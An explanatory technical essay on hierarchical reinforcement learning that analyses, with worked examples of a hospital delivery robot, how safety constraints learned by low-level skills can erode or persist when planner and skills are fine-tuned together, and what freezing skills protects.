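# Whether constraints built into low-level skills survive when planner and skills are fine-tuned together

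## What is a skill library, and where does a skill's constraint sit?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent makes decisions on more than one timescale. In its common two-level form, a *planner* picks what to do next and a *skill* produces the motor commands to do it. A *skill library* is the set of skills that one planner can use. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement to software. A programmer can call a library function without knowing how it works, and a robot with a skill for opening doors doesn't have to relearn the joint movements for every task. Many papers call the planner a manager or a high-level policy, and *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses "skill", "option" and "behavior prior" interchangeably.

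Some skills carry a *constraint*, a limit on what the skill does, such as slowing down near people. An engineer who later trains the whole agent on a new task may well reward it for that task alone. If this training changes the skills as well as the planner, the constraint may not survive. Few studies measure a skill's constraint before and after such training, and *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) calls the combination of safety constraints with hierarchical learning "largely unexplored". Studies more often test whether the agent can still do its old task or has kept its general knowledge, and an agent can pass both tests even if it no longer slows down near people.

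### A robot with three skills

Take a mobile robot with one arm that fetches supplies in a hospital. Its library holds three skills, "drive", "grasp" and "stop". In an empty corridor "drive" moves at 1.0 metre per second. With a person within 2 metres it drops to 0.3, because it learned to do so in its original training. A state in which the constraint changes what the skill does is a *trigger state*, and here that means any state with a person within 2 metres. (All numbers for this robot are illustrative.)

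Real libraries are similar but larger. The one in *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) has skills ranging from picking and placing to sweeping and hanging a broom on a nail, and a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) selects among them. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model plans using a library of learned robot skills. The skills in *ReSkill* (2026), a robot manipulation system, also include routines that turn depth images into object shapes and routines that check whether a grasp succeeded.

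### How a policy learns

A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment. For the robot, this is its position, its speed and its distance to the nearest person. An *action* is what the agent does next, here a wheel speed. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. The policy is usually a neural network, and its *weights*, written $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most formulations multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1, so they count for less.

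Suppose the robot earns 1 for a delivery and loses 0.01 for every second it takes. A person stands beside a 3-metre stretch of corridor. At full speed the stretch takes 3 seconds and at the slow speed 10, so slowing down costs 0.07. Say that the total reward from this point on is 0.87 if the robot rushes and 0.80 if it slows, and that the present policy slows nine times in ten. Its average is then 0.807. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between what that action leads to and what the policy gets on average from the same state:

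$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q$ is the expected total after taking action $a$, and $V$ is the policy's average. Rushing has an advantage of +0.063 and slowing has one of −0.007.

The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to move the weights so that expected reward rises fastest. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write it, leaving out the discount, as

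$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

and explain it in plain terms: a step in this direction makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely. The formula has no term for the reason an action came out worse. Under a reward for fast deliveries, slowing down for a person is simply a slightly bad action.

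*Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from already trained weights. Xie and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which pretraining supplies reusable skills and a later stage adapts them to a particular task.

### Two policies in one agent

*Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Florensa and colleagues, 2019) gives the notation that best fits the two-level agent. Every $p$ steps, the planner $\pi_h(z \mid s)$ chooses a command $z$ based on the state $s$. The skill $\pi_l(a \mid s, z)$ chooses an action $a$ at every step, based on the current state and that command. The subscripts h and l stand for high and low, and the two levels have separate weights, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_l$.

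The *interface* is what the planner passes to a skill. Li and colleagues mostly use an index, so that $z = 1$ might mean "drive" and $z = 2$ "grasp". Gorbov and colleagues pass a subgoal, a nearby state for the skill to reach within $k$ steps. *SkillPlug* (2026) passes a list of weights for mixing a shared set of skill vectors. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) passes a vector of noise to a diffusion policy, which turns noise into an action over several steps.

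With an index as the command, the behaviour of the whole agent is a mixture. *SkillVLA* (2026) writes such a mixture for two-armed robots, and for a single body it reduces to

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z \pi_h(z \mid s)\, \pi_l(a \mid s, z)$$

Suppose the hospital robot is next to a person, and its planner calls "drive" 80% of the time and "stop" otherwise. If "drive" rushes in 10% of cases, the robot rushes 8% of the time. Changing only the planner could raise that to at most 10%, by always calling "drive", whereas a change inside "drive" could raise it to 80% with the same planner.

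The number of networks in the library also matters. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* trains one policy per skill. Li and colleagues treat all the skills as a single conditional policy, so "drive", "grasp" and "stop" can share one set of weights. An update that improves grasping then also changes weights that "drive" depends on.

### Reward with a limit attached

A reward for deliveries leaves out the person in the corridor. The designer could subtract a penalty for rushing, but would then have to guess an exchange rate between seconds saved and people startled. The standard alternative is the constrained Markov decision process. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out, the environment produces a cost $C$ alongside the reward $R$, and the problem becomes

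$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d$$

where $d$ is a limit that the designer chooses. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this form among the most popular, and newer methods such as *CSPO* (2026) start from the same statement.

Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second it moves faster than 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a person, and it passes one person per delivery. Ignoring the discount, rushing past incurs a cost of 3 and slowing down incurs none, so a policy that slows down nine times in ten has an expected cost of 0.3. If the limit $d$ is 0.5, that policy satisfies the constraint even though the robot passes one person in ten at full speed, because the limit applies only to the average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*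 (2024) distinguishes cumulative limits like this one from instantaneous limits, which must hold at every step.

A limit on the probability of ever doing something unsafe lies between the two. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a cumulative limit can guarantee one. Over a run of $T+1$ steps, each unsafe state has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, each safe state has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected undiscounted total must be at most zero. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most $\delta$, so the chance of any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. But a policy can meet the probability limit without meeting the cumulative one. If a policy enters unsafe states in one run out of 200, for ten steps each time, it has a 0.5% chance of any unsafe step in a run but an expected 0.05 unsafe steps per run. With $\delta$ at 0.01, it meets the probability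 limit and fails the cumulative one. A report that a skill "satisfied its constraint" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of limit it refers to.

How the cost acts on the weights is easiest to see in a robot built for crowds. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, trained a simulated robot to follow one person among 39 others. One of its costs grows with the depth of the robot's intrusion into a safety region around any other person. They use three costs, but with a single cost their update replaces the ordinary advantage by

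$$A' = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $A_R$ is the advantage in reward, $A_C$ the advantage in cost, and $\lambda$ a multiplier that training raises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowers when it does not. For the hospital robot, rushing has a cost advantage of 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.023 is enough to turn its combined advantage negative, and from there the policy gradient favours slowing down.

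### Four places for the same limit

The slowing in "drive" could come from a penalty in its original training, from demonstrations in which nobody rushed past a person, from the range of commands the interface accepts, or from fixed code around the skill's output. All four may look identical on the ward floor, but a later weight update can affect them differently.

A cost used in training affects only the skill's weights. Gong and colleagues point out that the deployed robot runs only the actor network, which is the policy itself. The networks that estimated the costs and the multiplier are no longer used. The trained skill tends to keep its distance, but it contains no record of $d$. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far each update of their method can overshoot the limit, but the bound covers only updates that include the cost. Fine-tuning on delivery reward alone leaves the cost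 out, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero.

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, trained simulated running robots that were supposed to stay below a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, the agent whose reward left out the cost term ignored the limit and ran as fast as it could. The experiment measured compliance with the constraint directly, but this agent had never learned to respect the limit, so the result does not show whether an agent would lose a constraint it had already learned.

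Demonstrations also act through the weights, but their effect is harder to see. Nagahisa and colleagues built their base skill by imitation. Three trained policies each produced 5,000 episodes of walking-pace navigation among 30 simulated pedestrians, and only the successful episodes went into the training set. Since a collision ends an episode, the training set contained none. It may well have contained near misses, because a robot that squeezed past someone and arrived still counted as a success. Nothing in such data marks the absence of collisions as deliberate. To a network trained by imitation, slowing near people and hugging the left-hand wall are the same kind of regularity, and an update can change either.

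Limiting the range of commands gives only partial protection. Nagahisa and colleagues pass the noise vector they send to their skill through a function that keeps each component between −3 and 3, a range that covers nearly all values drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training the planner cannot push a command outside that range. For the hospital robot, the equivalent would be a "drive" skill that accepts target speeds only up to 0.5 metres per second. But $\theta_l$ determines the movement each command produces, so an update to $\theta_l$ can make a permitted command produce movement that it never produced before.

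Even when the skill's weights are fixed, a harmless command may not be enough to ensure safe behavior. Gorbov and colleagues describe a mobile robot that accelerates too hard on its way to a safe subgoal. They also found that a planner trained only to choose subgoals in safe regions would sometimes pick one behind an obstacle that the skill could not reach. To address these problems, they add a safety term to the training of both the planner and the skill.

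Fixed code is the only place where a weight update cannot change a constraint. *ReSkill* computes arm movements within the robot's real joint limits and checks the whole arm for collisions. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) computes each skill's action by solving an optimisation problem subject to safety constraints.

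### Which weights move

When the hospital robot gets a new task, its engineers can train it in three ways. They can leave the skills frozen and train only a planner, which Li and colleagues describe as the usual practice in earlier work. They can add an *adapter*, a small trainable addition to a frozen skill, such as a low-rank weight update or a correction to its actions. Or they can use *joint training*, which updates the planner and skills together on the new reward.

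| Regime | Planner's weights | Skill's original weights | Added weights | Can "drive" act differently on the same state and command? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen skills | move | fixed | none | no |
| Adapters | usually move | fixed | move | yes, through the addition |
| Joint training | move | move | none | yes |

Frozen libraries are still in use. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) mentions CaP-X, whose library is nine helper functions that were distilled from successful runs and then frozen. *SkillPlug* keeps its skills fixed and fine-tunes only lightweight components around them. The argument for joint training is better performance. Li and colleagues argue that fixed skills can considerably limit what the agent achieves on a new task. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, which a rigid door-opening skill cannot perform.

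Nagahisa and colleagues compared methods similar to all three regimes on one navigation skill, over 5,000 episodes and five random seeds. Steering the frozen skill through its noise input kept the success rate near its starting level, apart from a slight early dip in the densest crowd. Fine-tuning the skill directly lowered the success rate markedly, either temporarily or permanently, and so did adding a plain learned correction to the skill's actions. A correction with a limited scale and a gradual exploration schedule did much better, though its results varied more across seeds. Success means arriving without hitting a pedestrian, so the success rate combines task performance with a constraint. The reward penalised collisions throughout, so the drop cannot be due to a reward that omitted pedestrians. No planner was trained above the directly fine-tuned skill, so the experiment did not test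 joint training itself.

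## How does the planner's reward change a skill when both are trained?

Joint training uses the same reward for both levels, the planner and its skills. For the hospital robot, the delivery reward minus the time penalty applies to both the planner's decision to call "drive" and every wheel speed that "drive" then produces. Li and colleagues derive the gradient for both levels as the basis of HiPPO (Hierarchical Proximal Policy Optimization), their algorithm for training a planner and its skills together. Their derivation shows where a constraint could be added to the update, which doesn't include one by default.

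### One reward, two gradients

Call the record of states and actions in one run a trajectory, $\tau$, and its total reward $R(\tau)$. Over whole trajectories, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau)\, R(\tau)\big]$$

where $P(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the current weights. For an agent with a single policy, $P(\tau)$ is a product with one action probability per step, and the logarithm turns it into a sum. The physics of the environment also appears in the product, but it doesn't depend on the weights and drops out of the gradient.

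With two levels there is a complication. The record doesn't show which skill the planner chose, so each block of $p$ steps contributes a sum over all $n$ skills that could have produced it. Leaving out the environment's part,

$$P(\tau) \propto \prod_k \Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_h(z_j \mid s_{kp}) \prod_{t=kp}^{(k+1)p-1} \pi_l(a_t \mid s_t, z_j)\Big]$$

and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms.

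Li and colleagues get rid of the sum by assuming that the skills are distinct: each action the agent takes has a probability below some small $\epsilon$ under every skill except the one running. A whole block of $p$ actions then has a probability below $\epsilon^p$ under any wrong skill, and the gradient of that term is of order $p\,\epsilon^{p-1}$. Dropping the wrong skills leaves one product per block, and its logarithm does split. Finally they subtract from the reward what each level earns on average, which turns rewards into advantages and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The result has one sum for the planner and one for the skill:

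$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_h(z_{kp} \mid s_{kp})\, A(s_{kp}, z_{kp}) + \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_l(a_t \mid s_t, z_{kp})\, A(s_t, a_t, z_{kp})\Big]$$

The first sum moves the planner's weights towards skills that led to more reward than its average choice. The second moves the active skill's weights towards actions that led to more reward than that skill's average, as rushing did in the corridor.

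Li and colleagues checked the assumption on two simulated robots, a snake and a four-legged "ant", that collect apples and avoid bombs. The actions taken had an average probability of 0.31 to 0.44 under the running skill, while their highest probability under any other skill averaged 0.09 to 0.13. With about ten steps per block, the neglected terms are very small, and the approximate gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the exact one.

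A constraint may itself strain the assumption, since next to a person "drive" and "stop" might both brake. For a single run, the exact formula would then split the credit for braking between the two skills, while the approximation gives it all to the one that was running. Averaged over many runs, however, the two agree. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, get the same kind of skill gradient without assuming distinct skills, by treating each pair of state and running skill as a state in its own right:

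$$\sum_{s,z} \mu(s,z) \sum_a \nabla_{\theta_l} \pi_l(a \mid s,z)\, Q(s,z,a)$$

Here $\mu(s,z)$ measures how often the agent is in state $s$ with skill $z$ running, and $Q(s,z,a)$ is the expected task reward after action $a$.

Neither gradient contains the cost $C$ used to train "drive" to slow down. Klissarov and colleagues describe the option-critic as having "no option-specific objectives", and a speed limit for one skill would be such an objective. Bacon and colleagues note that their objective accepts any additional differentiable term, so a designer could add the cost back. *Skill-Critic* (Hao, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) trains both levels on the task reward, with the skill receiving the reward of each step and the planner the sum over the skill's fixed duration. It also adds a penalty that grows as the skill departs from its pretrained behaviour. That penalty covers all of the old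 behaviour alike and has no term for safety cost.

HiPPO limits how far a skill can move in one round of updates. It compares an action's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.1 in the direction the advantage favours, that sample no longer affects the update. But the old probability comes from the policy at the start of the current round, so the reference point moves with the skill. If the probability of rushing grew by a factor of 1.1 every round, it would rise from 2% to over 50% in 34 rounds.

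### Active removal

*Active removal* is the loss of a constraint because breaking it earns more task reward. The simplest case has one trigger state and two actions. Suppose that "drive" goes fast near people with probability $p$ and slowly otherwise. (From here on, $p$ is this probability and no longer the number of steps between the planner's choices.) A softmax policy, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, computes $p$ from a single number $u$, the *logit*:

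$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A large negative $u$ makes rushing rare. The expected reward is $pQ_{\text{fast}} + (1-p)Q_{\text{slow}}$, and its slope with respect to $u$ gives the expected update

$$\Delta u = \alpha\, p(1-p)\, A, \qquad A = Q_{\text{fast}} - Q_{\text{slow}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $A$ the advantage of fast over slow, 0.07 for the hospital robot.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, find the same factor $p(1-p)$ in a minimal learning problem and trace it to the fact that the agent produces its own training data. A skill that seldom rushes seldom generates evidence that rushing pays. If training is treated as continuous and $\alpha A = 1$, the number of updates needed to take $p$ from a starting value $p_0$ to one half is

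$$N = \frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

From 0.02 this takes about 57 updates, and from 0.0001 about 10,000. With $A = 0.07$ and a step size of 1, the counts are about 810 and 143,000. The number of updates therefore grows roughly in proportion to how rare violations are at the start.

Starting from $p = 0.0001$, the skill rushes less than 2% of the time until the last 57 of roughly 10,000 updates. Real updates also use samples. If a batch contains 1,000 encounters with people, about nine batches in ten at the starting rate contain no rushing and leave $p$ almost unchanged. An engineer who tracks the violation rate could see a flat line for most of the training and then a steep rise.

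Some common training choices weaken this protection. Bacon and colleagues found that their skills quickly became deterministic, so they added a bonus for random action choices, with a weight of 0.01 in their Atari experiments. With two actions, such a bonus works like an extra advantage of $0.01 \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ for rushing. At $p = 0.0001$ this is 0.092, more than the 0.07 that the hospital robot gains by saving time. The right weight depends on the scale of the rewards, but a bonus for exploration also encourages the skill to try the forbidden action.

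Imitation removes almost all of the protection, because demonstrations can supply violations that the skill would rarely produce itself. Schaul and colleagues show that when a policy learns from correct examples instead of its own attempts, the factor $p(1-p)$ becomes $1-p$, which is close to 1 when rushing is rare. If the robot rushes past people in the new demonstrations, then with a step size of 1, $p$ would reach one half after about 5 updates from 0.02 and about 10 from 0.0001.

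### Passive drift

*Passive drift* is the loss of a constraint because updates made for other states change weights that the trigger state shares. No person has to appear in the training at all. To see both mechanisms in one formula, write $u^*$ for the logit of going fast in the trigger state. One update over all the states that the skill visits changes it by approximately

$$\Delta u^* \approx \alpha \sum_s d(s)\, p_s(1-p_s)\, A_s\, K(s^*, s), \qquad K(s^*, s) = \nabla_\theta u^* \cdot \nabla_\theta u_s$$

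where $d(s)$ is how often the skill visits state $s$, and $p_s$ and $A_s$ are the probability and the advantage of going fast there. $K$ measures how far a weight change that raises the logit in $s$ also raises it in the trigger state. The contributions from trigger states are active removal, and those from all other states are passive drift. When rushing near people is rare, $p_s(1-p_s)$ is tiny in the trigger states. In the other states it may be large.

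A single shared weight is enough to cause drift. Schaul and colleagues study a policy with two situations, each with its own weight, and a third weight that both share. For the hospital robot, let the logit for driving fast be $w_1 + b$ near people and $w_2 + b$ on an empty ramp. At the start, "drive" takes ramps fast half of the time. The new task rewards fast ramps and has no people in it. Training raises the probability of taking a ramp fast to 99%, which increases the logit by 4.6. The weights $w_2$ and $b$ receive the same gradient, so each rises by 2.3. The logit near people also rises by 2.3 because it includes $b$.

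A skill that rushed past people 2% of the time before now does so 17% of the time, and one that did so once in 10,000 encounters now does so once in 1,000. The odds grow tenfold in both cases, so the rarity of violations slows active removal but not passive drift. Drift also speeds up active removal, which needs about 1,000 updates instead of 10,000 to raise $p$ to one half once drift has raised it from 0.0001 to 0.001.

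Drift can go in either direction. If the new task rewarded slow ramps, the same shared weight would make the robot more cautious near people. Giving each skill its own network stops updates to "grasp" from reaching "drive", but training "drive" in some states can still change what it does in others. The size of $K$ in a large network has to be measured and can't be determined from the toy model.

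### How the planner speeds up the loss

Both mechanisms would also work on a skill trained alone. A planner that learns at the same time adds a feedback loop. Suppose that near a person the planner calls "drive" with probability $q$ and otherwise "stop", which waits until the person has gone, and suppose that waiting takes as long as driving past slowly. The expected total is then $0.80 + 0.07\,qp$, and the two levels receive the updates

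$$\Delta u_{\text{skill}} = 0.07\,\alpha\, q\, p(1-p), \qquad \Delta u_{\text{planner}} = 0.07\,\alpha\, p\, q(1-q)$$

The planner shifts towards "drive" faster as the skill rushes more, which in turn makes the rushing grow faster because the planner calls the skill more often. If the planner calls "drive" in a fifth of the encounters, the change that took 57 updates before takes 284. If it calls "drive" in four fifths of them, the change takes 71.

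A related effect occurs when skills are learned from scratch. *Flexible Option Learning* (Klissarov and Precup, 2021) points out that most recent methods update only the skill that is running. A skill that has received some updates is then more likely to be picked again than one that still has its random starting weights, which the paper calls a "rich-get-richer" phenomenon. Its experiments measured task performance but no constraints, so the inference from this effect to a loosened safety limit rests on the formulas above.

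Their remedy is to update every skill the planner might have called in a given state, weighted by the probability of that call, so that neglected skills also learn. But this could spread violations of a constraint, because when one skill gets more reward by rushing past a person, the update also makes that action more likely in the other skills.

Some agents also learn when a skill should end, so reward can change how long the skill runs. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that the option-critic lowers a running skill's probability of stopping if the skill is worth more than a switch to a new one. A skill that earns more reward by rushing would then run for longer as well as more often. Bacon and colleagues, however, found that skills became shorter over time in their experiments, and added a small margin to keep them running. In HiPPO, reward can't change how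 long a skill runs, because the method draws the length of each skill's turn at random.

### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two standards of optimality, which differ in whether a skill serves its own objective or that of the whole agent. In a *recursively optimal* policy, each skill is optimal for its own objective, given the skills below it and regardless of why the planner called it. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy permits.

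In his example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, with a reward of −1 per move. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. A skill whose only objective is to leave the room takes the nearer door. If that is the lower door by one move, the robot makes one fewer move in the first room but four more in the second. The policy is recursively optimal, because each skill is optimal for its own task, but it isn't hierarchically optimal.

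Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, express the difference as a sum with three parts:

$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e$$

$Q_r$ is the reward during the next action, $Q_c$ is the reward from then until the current skill ends, and $Q_e$ is the reward after that. For "drive", $Q_e$ would include the reward for handing over the supplies. Dietterich's MAXQ method leaves out $Q_e$. In a simulated taxi task, Marthi and colleagues found that a learner without $Q_e$ took generous passengers to remote places slightly too often, because it didn't account for where the taxi would be afterwards.

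The advantages in HiPPO's gradient and the option-critic's include all the reward that follows an action. This joint training therefore aims at hierarchical optimality, although a gradient method may stop short of it. Bacon and colleagues note that their gradient measures how a small change in a skill affects the whole agent's return, while methods that give each skill its own reward ignore that wider effect.

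A skill's own objective can protect a constraint. If the objective of "drive" includes a large enough penalty for rushing, then rushing remains a bad choice for "drive" however much the planner would gain from an early arrival. Under hierarchical optimality, a constraint that exists only in the trained weights has no such protection. The best policy rushes because the hierarchy permits it and rushing earns more reward.

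But recursive optimality doesn't automatically protect a constraint. In MAXQ, a skill maximizes the task reward, including the time penalty, plus a *pseudo-reward* that the programmer attaches to the states in which the skill can end. A pseudo-reward at the end of the corridor is the same whether the robot slowed down or rushed past someone, unless the state records which it did. To protect the slowing, the designer would need to penalize rushing while the skill runs. Rushing lasts 3 seconds and adds 0.07 to the reward, so the penalty would have to exceed about 0.023 per second.

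Hierarchical optimality is limited in a way that can help safety. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define it as optimality among all policies consistent with a *partial program*, a hand-written program that leaves some choices open for learning. Their earlier paper, *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presents a design language that lets the user restrict the learner's policies in this way. If the program caps the robot's speed near people, every policy the learner considers obeys the cap, including the best one. But a new reward can reverse the robot's habit of slowing down if that habit was only learned and the program leaves speed open.

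Dietterich preferred recursive optimality because a skill that ignores its context is easier to learn and to reuse in other tasks. The drawback is lower reward, as with the robot that leaves by the wrong door. Marthi and colleagues avoid part of this trade-off by having the planner give the skill a value for each state in which the skill might end, so that it can take later rewards into account. If a deadline made early arrival very valuable, that value would count directly against slowing down.

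### When keeping the constraint also pays

None of these formulas has a built-in bias against safety. The sign of $A$ decides whether reward removes a constraint or reinforces it, and Li and colleagues used the same gradient to adapt fast-moving skills to a task that penalised speed. Suppose that a collision ruins the delivery, and that rushing past a person causes one with probability $c$. Rushing still saves 0.07 in time but now loses $c$ on average, so

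$$A = 0.07 - c$$

Above a collision risk of 7%, the task reward trains the robot to slow down, so it no longer actively removes the constraint. The feedback loop also reverses, so the planner calls "drive" less often if the skill still rushes.

The planner's reward protects a constraint only to the extent that breaking it hurts the task. When 5% of fast passes hit somebody, the gradient still pushes the skill towards rushing. A rule against startling patients gets no protection if startling them never delays a delivery.

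Drift can also weaken the constraint temporarily even when the reward supports it. In the model with one shared weight, suppose the task now rewards slowing near people and speed on ramps equally, and the robot meets both equally often. The robot starts out slowing near people 98% of the time and taking ramps fast half of the time. The factor $p(1-p)$ now works against the constraint, because a skill that almost always slows down produces almost no updates in favour of slowing. The ramp updates therefore dominate the shared weight at first. Under the equations of Schaul and colleagues, the rate of rushing near people rises from 2% to about 4% before the reward brings it back down. If the robot met fewer people than ramps, the rise would be larger and the recovery slower.

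Something similar may have caused the temporary drops in success rate that Nagahisa and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned their navigation skill directly, but we can't tell from success rates alone how much of a drop came from a weaker constraint.

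## What does freezing the skills protect, and what does it cost?

Freezing the skills prevents both active removal and passive drift of their constraints, because both require the skills' weights to change. But the planner still trains on the task reward, and it can learn to use the frozen skills in ways that increase that reward.

### The guarantee

If training leaves a skill's weights alone, then for every action, state and command

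$$\pi_l^{\text{after}}(a \mid s, z) = \pi_l^{\text{before}}(a \mid s, z)$$

If the frozen "drive" skill slowed down in a given state nine times in ten before fine-tuning, it still does afterward, however much the planner would gain from rushing. This holds only if everything between the sensors and the motors stays fixed. If "drive" shares a vision network with the planner and training updates that network, "drive" receives a different input for the same corridor.

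For the agent as a whole, let $v(s,z)$ be the probability that the skill breaks its limit in state $s$ under command $z$, and let $d(s)$ be how often the agent is in that state. Then

$$\text{violations per step} = \sum_s d(s) \sum_z \pi_h(z \mid s)\, v(s,z)$$

Freezing the skills fixes $v$. Training the planner still changes $\pi_h$, and therefore $d$, because different commands take the robot to different states. If $v$ is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and command, the rate can't exceed $\epsilon$ whatever the planner learns. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove a related result for skills learned from human preferences. If every skill is optimal under a learned utility that always ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, any planner that combines those skills is also safe. If the skills are suboptimal, the bound on violations grows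 with how far they are from optimal.

Limiting a skill's expected cost per person doesn't limit the total per delivery. The "drive" skill that rushes past one person in ten has an expected cost of 0.3 per person, which met the limit of 0.5 per delivery when the robot passed one person each time. If the new planner routes the robot through a waiting room as a shortcut, and it passes two people per delivery, the expected cost rises to 0.6 and breaks the limit, even though the skill hasn't changed.

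### New states, new commands and bad sequences

Suppose "drive" judges distance by how tall a person looks in the camera image, and everyone in its training was about 1.7 metres tall. It learned to slow down when a person looks as tall as one of those adults does from 2 metres away. A new task takes the robot to the children's ward, where a 1.1-metre child looks that tall only from 1.3 metres away, so the robot keeps moving at full speed until it is that close. The guarantee still holds, but it covers behaviour that nobody had tested.

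Training a skill only on safe examples may not help with this. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) point out in *SAFER* that unsafe actions then lie outside the training data, and generative models sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. PARROT, an earlier skill-learning method, gave high likelihood to unsafe actions in held-out data from a robotic grasping task. SAFER also trains on examples labelled unsafe, lowering their probability, and then updates only the planner on the new task. It had fewer safety violations and more successes than earlier methods, so what a skill learns before it is frozen matters.

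A planner can also send commands outside the range a skill was trained on. Suppose "drive" takes a target speed as its command, and its old planner never sent more than 1.0 metre per second. The skill learned to slow to 0.3 near people, but it may have learned this as 30% of the commanded speed. If so, when a new planner sends 3.0, the robot drives at 0.9 metres per second next to a person. The higher command makes no difference in an empty corridor, because the motors can't exceed 1.0. Near a person, it cuts the time for the 3-metre stretch from 10 seconds to 3.3 and adds 0.067 to the reward. The delivery reward therefore trains the planner to send 3.0, and the robot no longer slows to 0.3 near people, even though the skill hasn't changed.

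A planner that can only pick an index from a list cannot send unusual commands. For continuous commands, the designer can clip the range, as Nagahisa and colleagues did with their noise vector, or penalise unusual values. Lin and Brown penalise commands that are improbable under the distribution used to train the skills. A larger penalty made the agent safer but lowered its task reward, while a smaller one raised the reward and left the agent only mildly less safe.

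A sequence of familiar states and commands can still cause harm. Say the robot fetches supplies through a fire door that takes 8 seconds to open. The planner learns to call "drive" as far as the doorway and then "stop" until the next order arrives, which saves 0.08 per delivery. "Drive" still slows the robot down around people and "stop" still keeps it stationary, but the robot ends up holding a fire door open. A skill that acts only on the current state and command cannot control the order of the calls or how long each one lasts.

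Switching between skills can be dangerous in itself. In *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Duan and Abbeel (2017) found this with a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk in different directions. After a switch, the next skill could start from a pose that had not come up in its training. In all five runs they show, the robot fell over before its sixth switch. A fall is a failure of a task skill, not of a constraint, but "drive" could fail to slow down for the same reason if it took over from another skill at an unfamiliar speed.

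### Why designers freeze skills

The two best-known designs with frozen skills were not meant to protect a safety constraint. Florensa and colleagues wanted to solve tasks with rare rewards, such as reaching the end of a maze. They first trained one network on an empty plain, rewarding it for speed. The network takes one of six codes as an extra input, and a bonus for making the code easy to guess from the robot's position encourages the network to move the robot differently for each code. They then froze this network and trained a new planner for each task. The planner picks a code and keeps it for a fixed number of steps.

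The frozen skills improved exploration. In a million steps of random actions, a simulated swimming robot never got more than 2 units from its start along either axis, while choosing randomly among the frozen skills took it over a far larger area. Florensa and colleagues note that they could have trained the planner and skills together, but frozen skills already performed well enough. They also list fixed skills as a limitation of their method.

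Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *MCP*, give a reason closer to the subject of constraints. They keep their skills fixed to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which further training destroys what a network learned earlier. Their method, multiplicative compositional policies, lets several skills act at once. The planner gives each skill $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the agent draws its action from the weighted product

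$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)} \prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^{w_i}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each skill is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, so for each component of the action the product is normal too, with

$$\mu = \sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1}$$

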